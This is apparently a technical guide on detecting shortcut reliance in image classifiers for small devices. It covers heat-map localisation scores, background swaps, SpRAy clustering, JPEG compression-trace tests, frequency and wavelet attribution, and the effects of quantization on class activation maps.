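A tester who already has heat maps can turn them into a number before editing any images. The inside share is the fraction of a map's positive total that falls within the object's mask, which marks the cells or pixels that belong to the object:

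inside share = positive total inside the mask / positive total of the whole map

Suppose the object fills 12 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 map, or 24.5% of the area. A map with the same positive value in every cell would have an inside share of 24.5%, so this is the share to expect by chance. An inside share of 60% is 0.60 / 0.245 = 2.45 times chance. An inside share of 20% is 0.82 times chance, so the average cell outside the object has a higher value than the average cell on it.

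A model can rely on a shortcut even when the inside share is high. In one invented map, the 12 object cells have a value of 5 each, for a total of 60, and the other 37 cells share a total of 40 evenly. In a second map, the object cells are the same, but four corner cells have a value of 10 each and the rest are 0. Both maps have an inside share of 60%, but the second might come from a model that relies heavily on a copyright tag.

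The preprint by Lapuschkin and colleagues uses a ratio that separates these cases:

outside-inside ratio = average of the positive values outside the object / average of the positive values inside it

Both averages exclude cells with a value of zero or below, so a few bright cells in the corner raise the ratio even if the rest of the background is empty.

The pointing game is simpler because it uses only the highest value in the map. The score for a class is the percentage of images in which that value lies inside the mask. The score expected by chance is again the object's share of the area. A device could save only the position of the highest cell for each image, but this would lose any second bright area in the map.

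| Invented map | Inside share | Multiple of chance | Outside-inside ratio | Highest value on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object bright, background evenly faint | 60% | 2.45 | 0.22 | yes |
| Object bright, four corner cells brighter | 60% | 2.45 | 2.00 | no |
| Background evenly brighter than object | 20% | 0.82 | 1.30 | no |

The area share is also an imperfect baseline. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the picture, so a map that always highlights the middle would beat this baseline without depending on the object. To check for this, a tester can score each map with the mask from another photograph of the same class. If the inside share hardly drops, the maps highlight where such objects usually appear rather than the object in the picture.

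### Masks and class averages

The best masks are outlines drawn by people, such as those ImageNet-S provides for ImageNet photographs. Many collections have only boxes around the objects. The objects that Bersch and colleagues cut out filled on average about 53% of their boxes, so nearly half of a typical box was background. If the box were used as the mask, grass between a cow's legs would count as part of the cow, and a model that relied on that grass would pass the check.

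Software can make masks from boxes. Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. An engineer without boxes can run a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects, on a server. The model doesn't have to fit on the device because the check needs masks only for the test images. Someone should still compare a sample of the masks with the photographs. A segmentation model is likely to fail on camouflaged or partly hidden objects, and the classifier may also depend most on the background in those images.

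The next step is to reduce the mask to the size of the heat map. In the earlier example, a 96-pixel object fills four cells of a 7 × 7 grid and partly covers twelve more. Suppose each of these 16 cells has a value of 1 and the whole map adds up to 20. Counting only the full cells gives an inside share of 20%, and counting every touched cell gives 80%. Weighting each cell by the fraction the object covers gives 45%, and is the most sensible choice. The corresponding area shares are 8%, 33% and 18%, so the multiple of chance is 2.45 in all three cases. An inside share published without its area share is therefore hard to interpret.

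Averaging multiples of chance over a class can also mislead, because one tiny object can make the whole class look excellent. Suppose one object covers 2 of 49 cells and has an inside share of 40%, which is 9.8 times chance, and another covers 30 cells and has an inside share of 50%, which is 0.82 times chance. The average of the two multiples is 5.3, while dividing the average inside share by the average area share gives 1.4.

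Averages can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images in a class. Suppose 80% of horse photographs have an inside share of 70%, and the other 20%, which contain a tag, have one of 10%. The class average is 58%, which looks unremarkable. A tester should also report the percentage of images below chance and look at the images with the lowest shares.

### When the inside share misleads

Each cell depends on more than the pixels beneath it, so a bright cell on the object may reflect the background next to it. This mixing of information between locations can be much stronger in vision transformers. Bersch and colleagues decoded the patches of the transformer ViT-B/16 into class predictions, using images with pasted objects. The objects covered about 10% of the image on average, but in the clearest correct predictions, patches supporting the object's class had spread over most of the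 grid by the final layer. A map of these patches would have a low inside share even though the evidence came from the object.

The class that the patches support can also differ from the network's answer. In some images, many patches supported the correct class, but the network still gave the wrong label because its class token, the extra vector it uses for the final decision, moved away from that class in the last layer. For transformers, changing the image and measuring the effect is safer than relying on the patches.

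Negative values cause another problem, because the inside share ignores them. Suppose the object's cells contain +30 and −50 in total and the background contains +20. The inside share is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%, but the object lowers the score by 20 overall. The preprint shows something similar in the Fisher-vector classifier, where water counted strongly towards "boat", while boats below the horizon often counted against it because they hid the water. When an exact CAM is available, testers can avoid this problem by summing all the values, including negative ones, separately inside and outside the object.

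A low inside share isn't always a fault. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested had unusually high outside-inside ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together in cluttered rooms. As with the basketball court, the task determines whether such context is a shortcut, so the tester has to decide which cues are acceptable before setting a threshold.

Finally, some cues have no location. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that heat maps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the picture's colour profile. Heat maps also can't highlight something that is absent, so they can't show that a model labelled a scene "empty" because it contains no shadow.

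### Changing the background

A suspiciously low inside share calls for a direct test. The tester keeps the object's pixels and replaces the rest with a plain colour, a blurred copy or another background, then runs the model again. A useful result to record is the margin:

margin = logit of the correct class − highest logit of any other class

The margin can show effects too small to change accuracy, which changes only when the margin crosses zero. A test that follows the design of Xiao and colleagues measures the effect of the background's class as the average margin with same-class backgrounds minus the average with other backgrounds. For example, a hypothetical model might have an average margin of 4.0 on the original photographs, 3.1 with same-class backgrounds and 0.4 with other backgrounds. Its margin falls by 3.6 between the original photographs and those with other backgrounds, and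 the background's class accounts for 2.7 of that fall.

Each kind of replacement tests something different. Plain backgrounds show how well the model works with the object alone. Bersch and colleagues found that these backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points in their representative networks, with little difference between black, white and random noise. Blurring removes texture but leaves colours that may still suggest the class. Accordingly, accuracy on Xiao and colleagues' blurred images was higher than on black backgrounds but lower than on sharp backgrounds of the same class. Swaps are the most useful test for a camera that will move to new places, since they show what happens when the scenery suggests a wrong answer.

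It is hard to remove an object from a picture without leaving clues to what it was. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and tested it on pictures with the object blacked out. It named the correct class for 55.8% of images when the black area had the object's outline, but only 34.0% when the black area was a box, evidently because the outline revealed the object's shape. A box still reveals the object's size, so they also filled the gap with strips of the surrounding background.

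A horse pasted onto a beach can look unnatural, so a model may fail because of hard edges or mismatched lighting rather than because of the beach. The main control for this is the same-class swap, which has the same defects. If a model ignores backgrounds, a wrong background should have no additional effect. Bersch and colleagues also measured 18 properties of their images, including the position, size and outline of the object, and found that none varied much with distance. Controlling for position, size and the difficulty of each background and object reduced the average fall in accuracy from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but the effect remained in all 35 networks. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, differences in brightness and colour along the object's edge explained almost none of the remaining effect.

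These controls can't rule out every difference between individual pairs. For example, a fish may match the lighting of one underwater scene better than that of any street. Pasted backgrounds also carry compression traces, so both groups of backgrounds should come from files saved in a similar way. In the most convincing version, an engineer avoids pasting by photographing the same leaf or cup in front of several real backgrounds with the camera the device will use.

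The test is fast enough to run on the final model file. For 1,000 photographs with five same-class and five other-class background swaps each, the model processes 11,000 images, including the originals. At the 12.1 milliseconds per image that Le and colleagues list for MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Nano, this takes a little over two minutes. Unlike gradient methods, the test works the same way on a quantized model.

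### Grouping heat maps with SpRAy

Swaps work best when the tester already suspects a cue, and looking through thousands of heat maps for new suspects is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the maps into groups, so that a person needs to examine only a few from each. For one class at a time, it works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every image and shrink all maps to the same small size.
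2. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
3. Build a matrix W that contains 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and a matrix D with the number of links of each map on its diagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W and use them to estimate the number of groups.
5. Assign the maps to groups and look at the photographs in each.

L has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no links to the others. If three of five maps are all linked to each other and the other two are linked only to one another, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real groups usually have some links between them, so SpRAy looks for a jump from eigenvalues near zero to larger ones. For example, if a weak link with a value of 0.1 joined these two groups, the second eigenvalue would rise to about 0.08, still far below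 the third.

For the horse photographs and the Fisher-vector classifier, the analysis found four groups. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. In the remaining two, the maps highlighted the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they checked the heat maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane images, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The same could happen on a device whose camera software pads images differently from the training software.

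A 7 × 7 map takes 49 bytes at one byte per value. The map's scale and an image number add four bytes each, for a total of 57 bytes, so 10,000 maps take 570 kB. They would fit in the 2 MB of flash on the microcontroller that Dehghani and colleagues plan for, if the program and model leave enough room. If each map instead had one value per pixel of a 224 × 224 image, 10,000 maps would take 502 MB.

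The grouping is better done on a laptop or server. A full table of distances between 10,000 maps takes 400 MB at four bytes per distance, although the software can discard most of it after finding the nearest neighbours. The photographs are a bigger storage problem, and they are needed because a group of 49-value maps means little to someone who can't see the photographs they came from. A device with limited storage could keep every map but only a random sample of photographs.

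SpRAy has difficulty with rare shortcuts. With 10,000 maps, k is about 9, so a group of fewer than ten images always has links to other maps and can't be completely separate from them. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label groups of images in data with very strong shortcuts and few counterexamples, and report that it struggled with the severe imbalance and with complex features.

The method also groups maps mainly by where they are bright. This works for a tag that is always in the same corner, but maps highlighting a sticker that appears in different places would be scattered across many groups. Horses on the left and horses on the right may also form separate groups even though the model treats them alike. Each group is therefore only a suggestion of what to test, and people may not recognise a shortcut they weren't expecting. In the horse case, edited photographs were needed to confirm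 that the tag changed the model's answer.

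## Detecting reliance on image-compression traces

To test whether a model relies on JPEG traces, an engineer saves the same scene with different JPEG settings and checks whether the model's score changes. To interpret the result, the engineer needs to know what JPEG removes and what it leaves behind.

### How JPEG changes a picture

JPEG software usually converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and it often halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then processes each channel in four steps:

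1. It cuts the channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. This rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients, each measuring how strongly the block contains a particular pattern of light and dark.
3. It divides each coefficient by the entry in the same position of an 8 × 8 table.
4. It rounds each result to a whole number and stores it. This is coefficient rounding.

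For pixel values p(x,y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the coefficient for pattern (u,v) is

coefficient(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ p(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other index. Coefficient (0,0) is eight times the block's average, and coefficient (7,7) measures the strength of the finest checkerboard pattern in the block.

To open the file, software multiplies each stored number by its table entry and reverses the DCT. Coefficient rounding is where the detail disappears. In a common table for brightness, the entry for the finest checkerboard is 99 at quality 50. A coefficient of 40 becomes 40/99 = 0.40, which rounds to 0, so the block loses a pattern that changed its pixels by up to about 10 of 255 grey levels. Other quality settings rescale the table:

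| Quality setting | Table entry | 40 divided by the entry | Stored number | Coefficient after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 4.0 | 4 | 40 |
| 75 | 50 | 0.80 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 248 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

At quality 75, the pattern comes back stronger than it was. Broad patterns change less because their table entries are smaller. At quality 50, the entry for the broadest vertical stripes is 11, so a coefficient of 40 is rounded to the nearest multiple of 11 and comes back as 44.

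A JPEG picture therefore lacks some fine detail, and its coefficients are multiples of the table entries. JPEG rounds each block separately, which leaves faint seams every eight pixels. Saving the file as a lossless PNG preserves all these traces, so a file's extension doesn't reliably show whether the image was once a JPEG.

### Resizing and the device's camera

Most models receive a resized photograph. Shrinking mixes neighbouring pixels, so the coefficients no longer fall on multiples of the table entries. The seams between blocks weaken but may remain. Shrinking a picture from 500 pixels to 224 reduces the distance between seams from 8 pixels to 3.6. Shrinking it from 1,024 pixels reduces the distance to 1.75, which is too small for the resized picture to show, because a repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat. Software that doesn't smooth the picture before shrinking it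 can turn such seams into a false pattern with wider spacing.

Detail lost to compression leaves a trace in a shrunken image only if the image is still large enough to show such detail. Shrinking an image from 500 to 224 pixels removes roughly the finer half of the patterns in each direction. Compression at high quality settings mostly affects those fine patterns, so it should leave little trace in the smaller image. Low quality settings also distort broader patterns, which remain after shrinking.

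The camera on a device may produce different compression traces from those in the training images, or none. Suppose engineers train a model on JPEG files from the web, which their software opens and then shrinks. On the device, the camera's processor may shrink the picture and pass it to the model without using JPEG. Or it may compress the picture after shrinking it, which puts seams exactly eight pixels apart in the model's input. In either case, a model that learned the training traces gets a misleading cue, even though the scene looks normal.

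Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, advise compressing images on the device with JPEG if the training images were compressed that way. This makes sense when every class has the same compression traces. But if only some classes were compressed in training, compressing every picture on the device would bias the model's predictions towards those classes.

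### Detectors that recognised JPEG

The clearest evidence that ordinary classifiers learn these traces comes from detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight image generators. The photographs were JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, and the generated pictures were PNGs. Five other collections they examined had nearly the same imbalance. In one of these, the photographs were also PNGs, but most had previously been JPEGs.

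Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Accuracy fell sharply even at quality 95, because the detectors labelled many generated images as natural. The detectors may have learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a natural image, or compression may have destroyed the faint marks that a generator leaves.

To distinguish between these explanations, they compressed natural photographs, which contain no generator marks to destroy. They started with uncompressed photographs of faces and used a detector trained on Midjourney images.

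| Version of the natural photographs | Share labelled natural |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

Every row used the same scenes, so compression made the detector more likely to output "natural". The table doesn't show whether the detector responded to added distortion or to missing detail, but either would be a shortcut.

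The result is also indirect evidence that traces can remain after resizing. The photographs were 1,024 pixels wide, and the detector shrinks its input to 224. Only the broadest patterns in each block fit into such a small picture, and at quality 95 their table entries are 1 or 2, so compression changes them little. The 14-point rise is therefore surprising. Perhaps the detector was sensitive to tiny changes, or the resizing software turned some finer patterns into false broader ones.

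Retraining supports the same conclusion. Grommelt and colleagues selected natural photographs saved at quality 96, compressed an equal number of generated pictures to match, and retrained the detectors on both. Across pictures from all the generators, average accuracy at quality 95 rose from 53.91%, barely above guessing, to 67.17%. At quality 60 it rose only from 50.58% to 55.07%, so matching the files did not make the detectors robust to strong compression.

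Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator produces images of one size, while the photographs vary, so shrinking them all to 224 pixels distorts them by different amounts. When Grommelt and colleagues matched both compression quality and size, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, although the training set was less than a quarter as large.

### An audit of detectors without training

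The same imbalance can distort a test even if the detector never learned from it. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined detectors that calculate a score with an existing network instead of training a classifier. One of these detectors passes a picture through an image generator's encoder and decoder and measures how much the picture changes, because generated pictures usually change less. Zhou and Wang tested it on 800 real and 700 generated pictures from GenImage.

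Zhou and Wang report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen generated picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For one version of the detector, AUROC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at quality 50, which made compression appear to help detection. They explain that the real photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression initially harmed them less than it harmed the generated PNGs.

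When every picture was first saved at quality 95, the rise from that setting to quality 50 was 0.011, half as large as without this step. Most of that rise came from pictures generated by BigGAN. These differences are small for a test of 1,500 pictures, and saving everything at quality 95 doesn't fully equalise the files, because the real photographs have then been JPEG-compressed twice. The correction changed no detector's AUROC on otherwise unaltered pictures by more than about 0.01. The imbalance mainly affected the detectors' apparent robustness to compression, which is what matters to an engineer choosing a model for a new camera.

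### Why a heat map can look correct

JPEG changes textured areas more than smooth ones. In a block of clear sky, the high-frequency coefficients are already close to zero, so rounding them to zero changes the image very little. Fur and leaf veins have larger high-frequency coefficients, and rounding distorts these textures more. A network that detects this distortion may therefore respond most strongly where the animal or leaf is.

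In an invented example, a fox fills the top two cells of a 2 × 2 map and smooth snow fills the bottom two. A feature map that responds to JPEG distortion has a value of 3 in each fox cell and 1 in each snow cell. If the class "fox" relies only on this feature map, 75% of its CAM falls on the fox, which covers 50% of the area. The inside share is then 1.5 times chance, even though the network is detecting JPEG distortion and not the fox itself.

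Background swaps can also miss this fault, and comparing heat maps from before and after compression is unreliable. If compression raises every cell by 0.5, the logit rises by 0.5, but the Pearson correlation between the maps is exactly 1. The tester therefore has to record the logits as well. Heat maps are similarly unreliable for detecting reliance on other signals that people barely notice, such as slight blur in the background.

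Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the problem by planting a trace. They used ProtoPNet, a network that compares regions of a photograph with prototypes, which are its internal descriptions of patches from training photographs, such as the head of a particular bird. For each prototype, the network produces a heat map showing how similar each region is to it, and it bases its decision on the highest similarity in each map. ProtoPNet's designers intended people to be able to follow this reasoning.

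The training set contained photographs of 200 bird species. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 species at random and compressed their photographs at quality 20. They tested three versions of ProtoPNet, each built on a different existing network, first with the same species compressed and then with no added compression.

| Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same species compressed | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
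| No added compression | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |

Accuracy on the species whose photographs were compressed in training probably fell even further than these averages. The original photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests. If accuracy on those 100 species was close to the figure in the first row, accuracy on the rest must have fallen to between 9% and 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the heat maps do not meaningfully show how important the compression traces are. When given compressed photographs, the networks matched sensible parts of the birds to the prototypes. When given the originals, which look almost the same to a person, their similarity scores dropped sharply. The best-matching prototypes also changed, so the scores did not just fall uniformly.

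In a second experiment, they compressed each training photograph at quality 20 with a probability of one half, regardless of species. Accuracy was then 76% to 78% on the original photographs and 75% to 77% on the version with photographs of 100 species compressed. Compressing at random removed most of the problem, though some similarity scores still changed unexpectedly.

Randomly compressing the training images is less effective if only some of them were already compressed. Grommelt and colleagues point out that those images are then compressed twice and the others once, which leaves different traces. Saving the images in all classes from uncompressed originals at the same settings avoids this.

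### Sweeping the quality setting

The simplest test starts with photographs that have never been compressed. The engineer saves each one at several quality settings, perhaps 95, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and runs the model on all seven versions, including the original. The colour settings, resizing software and order of steps should stay the same. Since every version shows the same scene, differences in the model's logits come from compression.

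Detail lost to compression usually lowers the correct class's logit, slowly at first and faster at low quality. A learned compression trace tends to raise the logit of one class in photographs of many different things, and may do so even under light compression. In the test on natural faces, almost three quarters of the total rise happened between the PNG and quality 95, a change that people rarely notice.

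Averages should be separate for each class, because a trace that helps one class and harms another can leave overall accuracy unchanged. As with background swaps, the margin can show effects too small to change the predicted label.

The sweep requires 7,000 forward passes for 1,000 photographs. At MobileNetV2's speed on a Jetson Nano, this takes 85 seconds, plus the time to save the files.

If the only available photographs are JPEGs, they contain compression traces before the sweep begins. Compressing them again at lower quality can still reveal that the model is sensitive to compression, but it can't show how the model behaves without those traces. To test that, the engineer needs new photographs in an uncompressed format, ideally from the device's own camera.

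### Crossing class with quality

A sweep shows that compression affects the model. To find out whether the cause is a learned trace or lost detail, the engineer can compare two classes at two quality levels. Suppose a waste sorter's training photographs of cans came from a website that saves small JPEG files, while its photographs of bottles came straight from a camera. The test uses uncompressed photographs of both and a compressed copy of each. For every picture, the engineer records

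s = logit of "can" − logit of "bottle"

A positive s favours "can". The averages below are invented:

| | Uncompressed | Compressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | +3.0 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Bottles | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

The average of the two changes is (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 1.5, so compression pushes pictures towards "can" whatever they show. The difference between the classes also shrinks from 6.0 to 4.0, a loss of 1.0 for each class, so the model has lost some of the detail it uses to tell them apart. Together, the two effects reproduce the table: 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 for cans and 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 for bottles.

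If lost detail had been the only effect, the average for cans would have fallen to +2.0 and the average for bottles would have risen to −2.0, so the two changes would have cancelled out. If a learned trace had been the only effect, both averages would have risen by 1.5. All four averages in the table have the correct sign, so a test that counts only correct labels could miss most of these changes.

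The calculation is valid only if losing detail harms both classes equally, which may not be true. If the model recognises bottles by the small print on their labels and cans by their broad shape, compression may push bottles towards "can" even if the model never learned to use compression traces. The row for cans is better evidence. Compression removes detail from cans too, so a higher "can" score is hard to explain unless the model treats compression as a cue. The control with natural photographs in *Fake or JPEG?* was persuasive for the same reason.

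In their malta peel test, which corresponds to the row for bottles, Jahan and colleagues degraded pictures of other waste. They found few mistakes, so a strong shortcut is unlikely, but a small shift in the logits can't be detected from the labels.

When the rows disagree, the engineer can train a second model on files that were all processed with the same settings, then repeat the test. If the shift towards "can" disappears, differences between the original training files probably caused it.

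### Removing frequency bands

A third test removes one group of DCT coefficients at a time. In an 8 × 8 block, patterns with the same value of u + v lie on a diagonal of the coefficient grid and are about equally fine. The 15 diagonals, or bands, range from the block average to the finest checkerboard. The engineer sets one band to zero in every block, reverses the DCT and runs the model. Each photograph takes 16 forward passes, including one for the original, so 1,000 photographs take 16,000 passes, or a little over three minutes on the same Jetson Nano.

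The engineer should remove the bands before resizing the picture, so that the blocks line up with those JPEG uses. Testing both an uncompressed and a compressed copy helps, because strong compression has already emptied the finest bands and removing them from the compressed copy changes nothing. If removing them from the uncompressed copy raises the score for "can", the model may be using missing detail as a cue.

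Removing frequency bands can also produce pictures unlike any in the training set, especially if it removes the block averages. A large drop in accuracy is then partly due to the model's difficulty with unfamiliar pictures.

Şirin and colleagues applied a similar method to the whole image instead of 8 × 8 blocks. They transformed each colour channel as a whole, removed one diagonal at a time from all the validation images and recorded how far accuracy fell. Each diagonal took one pass over the validation set. A 224 × 224 image has 447 diagonals, so testing all of them on 1,000 photographs at MobileNetV2's speed would take about an hour and a half.

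Their datasets included tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, where the useful information is mostly in fine texture. The networks relied heavily on the lowest frequencies, which carry the overall colour and gradual changes in brightness. Şirin and colleagues attribute these to shading, camera effects and backgrounds, so the shortcuts they describe differ from JPEG traces, although both can extend across the whole picture.

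They then trained new networks without the lowest frequencies. On the ground-surface photographs, ResNet-50's average accuracy over six training set-ups rose from 69.0% to 76.0% after they removed a single diagonal from both the training and validation images. MobileNetV3 also improved on the tissue, fabric and ground images. The reliance was stronger with smaller images: as the width fell from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56, the lowest diagonal's contribution to accuracy on the ground surfaces rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. This matters for microcontrollers, which often use small inputs.

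Removing low frequencies also improved their detection of AI-generated images, by up to 25% when they trained on one generator and tested on another. This result needs caution because the images came from GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs. Removing a few of the lowest diagonals leaves most JPEG traces in place, so some of the improvement may come from greater reliance on those traces. Repeating the experiment with files of equal quality would test this.

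### Attribution by frequency

If gradients are available, a single backward pass can estimate the importance of every DCT coefficient. Write x for the image as a list of pixel values, D for the DCT as a matrix and z = Dx for the coefficients. The DCT in the formula above is orthonormal, meaning that the rows of D have length one and are at right angles to each other. The transpose of D therefore reverses the transform:

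x = Dᵀz

The model's score f can then be written as f(Dᵀz), and the chain rule gives

∂f/∂z = D × ∂f/∂x

The gradient with respect to the coefficients is therefore the DCT of the pixel gradient. A program computes the pixel gradient, applies the DCT to each block and adds up the results by frequency band.

For example, suppose two pixels have values of 10 and 6, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1. An orthonormal transform replaces each pair of numbers with their sum and difference, both divided by √2. The pixel values become 11.31 and 2.83, and the gradients become 0.141 and 0.283. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 1.6 for the sum and 0.8 for the difference. The total is 2.4, the same as for the pixels (10 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.1), but it is now divided by pattern instead of by location.

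This also gives an estimate of how JPEG will affect the score. If z′ is the list of coefficients after coefficient rounding, then

change in score ≈ Σ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂f/∂zᵢ

If a coefficient of 40 has a gradient of 0.01 and rounds to zero, the estimated change is −0.4. Adding up these changes by frequency band suggests which part of the compression affected the decision. The pixel values and gradients must use the same scale. For colour files, the calculation must also include the conversion to brightness and colour channels, which isn't orthonormal.

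The estimate is accurate only while the gradients stay roughly constant. Strong compression changes thousands of coefficients at once, which may change the gradients too. The engineer should therefore save the picture as a JPEG, run the model and compare the actual change in the score with the estimate. If the two don't match, removing bands is more reliable.

### Wavelet maps

DCT bands show which patterns matter across all blocks. A wavelet transform keeps both the scale of a pattern and its location. In its simplest form, it replaces neighbouring pixels with their average and differences, then repeats this on the averages. The first set of differences describes details one to two pixels wide, and each later set describes details about twice as large as the set before.

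*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which computes the gradient of the score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. The derivation is like the one for the DCT, and the basic map takes one forward and one backward pass. Two improved versions repeat the calculation, one to average the gradients over noisy copies of the picture and the other to apply Integrated Gradients to the wavelet coefficients.

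With EfficientNet-B0 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the integrated version had an insertion area minus deletion area of 0.370, compared with 0.061 for Grad-CAM. This version of the test inserts and removes wavelet coefficients, which may favour a method that ranks them. The integrated version had a lower score than ordinary Integrated Gradients (0.165 compared with 0.219) on another measure, the correlation between the importance of a group of features and the fall in the model's score when that group is removed.

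Summing the map at each scale shows how much the model relies on that scale. Kasmi and colleagues used WAM to compare a standard ResNet with ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to pixels. The standard network relied more on fine scales. This suggests that ordinary training leaves a network more vulnerable to JPEG's changes, although the experiment didn't involve JPEG.

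An engineer should compare a network's profile with that of an untrained copy before drawing conclusions about what the network learned. When Kasmi and colleagues replaced more and more of a trained ResNet-18 with untrained layers, the integrated maps changed less than the noise-averaged ones. They explain that even random networks tend to give coarse scales more importance.

An earlier method, the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), needs no gradients. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) lay a 28 × 28 grid over the image's wavelet transform and weaken its cells in many combinations. They turn each result back into a picture and run the model on it. For each cell, they estimate the share of the variation in the model's score that involves that cell, alone or with others.

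This method takes N(K + 2) forward passes for K cells and N samples. With the 784-cell grid and the recommended eight samples, one map takes 8 × 786 = 6,288 passes, or 76 seconds at MobileNetV2's speed on the Jetson Nano. Occlusion on a 14 × 14 grid takes 197 passes.

In one example, WCAM separated the evidence for a fox into fine fur and larger outlines at the ear, and the overall shape of a hind leg. On MobileNet, the average correlation between WCAM's importance values and the effect of removing features was 0.105, better than RISE (−0.025) but worse than Integrated Gradients (0.130). These averages cover only 100 photographs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

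The wavelet maps may show that fine detail on the fox matters, but like a spatial map, they can't reliably distinguish real fur from JPEG distortion, because both can occupy the same place and scale. The engineer still has to save the picture at another JPEG quality and check whether the score changes.

### Tests without gradients

A device that only returns scores can run the quality sweep, the comparison of class and quality, and the band removal. It can also run WCAM, but too slowly for regular use. DCT attribution and WAM both require gradients, so they usually have to run on a server.

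| Test | Gradients needed | Model runs per photograph | Time on a Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and quality, two versions | no | 2 | 0.02 s |
| Quality sweep, seven versions | no | 7 | 0.08 s |
| Removal of 15 bands in 8 × 8 blocks | no | 16 | 0.19 s |
| Removal of 447 bands in the whole image | no | 448 | 5.4 s |
| WCAM | no | 6,288 | 76 s |
| DCT attribution or basic WAM | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | depends on the software |

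The times are based on 12.1 milliseconds per forward pass and don't include altering the pictures. With 8 × 8 blocks, a straightforward program needs about 4.8 million multiplications to apply the DCT to a 224 × 224 colour picture and reverse it, less than 2% of the roughly 300 million in a MobileNetV2 forward pass.

The device can reproduce the effects of JPEG's coefficient rounding without writing a JPEG file. For each block in turn, it applies the DCT, divides the coefficients by the quantisation table, rounds them, multiplies by the table again and reverses the DCT. This needs working memory for only a few hundred numbers. If the training files also had reduced colour resolution, the program has to copy that step. It should make these changes before the device resizes the picture, because that is when JPEG compression would normally happen.

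A sweep can use unlabelled photographs from the field, because the device can record how each class's logit changes with quality without checking whether its answers are correct. If changing the quality raises the logit for "can" in pictures of bottles, paper and empty belts, the engineer should check how the training photographs of cans were saved.

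## How quantization and pruning change the model and its heat maps

Engineers usually measure a network's accuracy again after quantizing or pruning it, and often find it almost unchanged. The heat maps may still look quite different. The smaller network may rely on other parts of the picture, or it may work much as before while the explanation method magnifies tiny numerical differences. Only the first would affect how much the network relies on a shortcut.

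### Same class, different map

Suppose a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One map responds to spots on a leaf, which fills the upper half of the photograph, and the other responds to soil. For the class "blight", the weights are 0.29 for spots and 0.31 for soil. A very coarse quantization with steps of 0.2 rounds them to 0.2 and 0.4.

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Mean |
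|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot feature map | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Soil feature map | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CAM before rounding | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| CAM after rounding | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The logit for blight stays at 1.2 because the rounding errors of −0.09 and +0.09 cancel. If "healthy" has a weight of 0.2 for both feature maps, its logit stays at 0.8, so the network still predicts blight. But the inside share drops from 48% to 33%. This drop reflects a real change in the network, because removing the soil response would lower the blight logit by 0.62 before rounding and by 0.80 afterwards.

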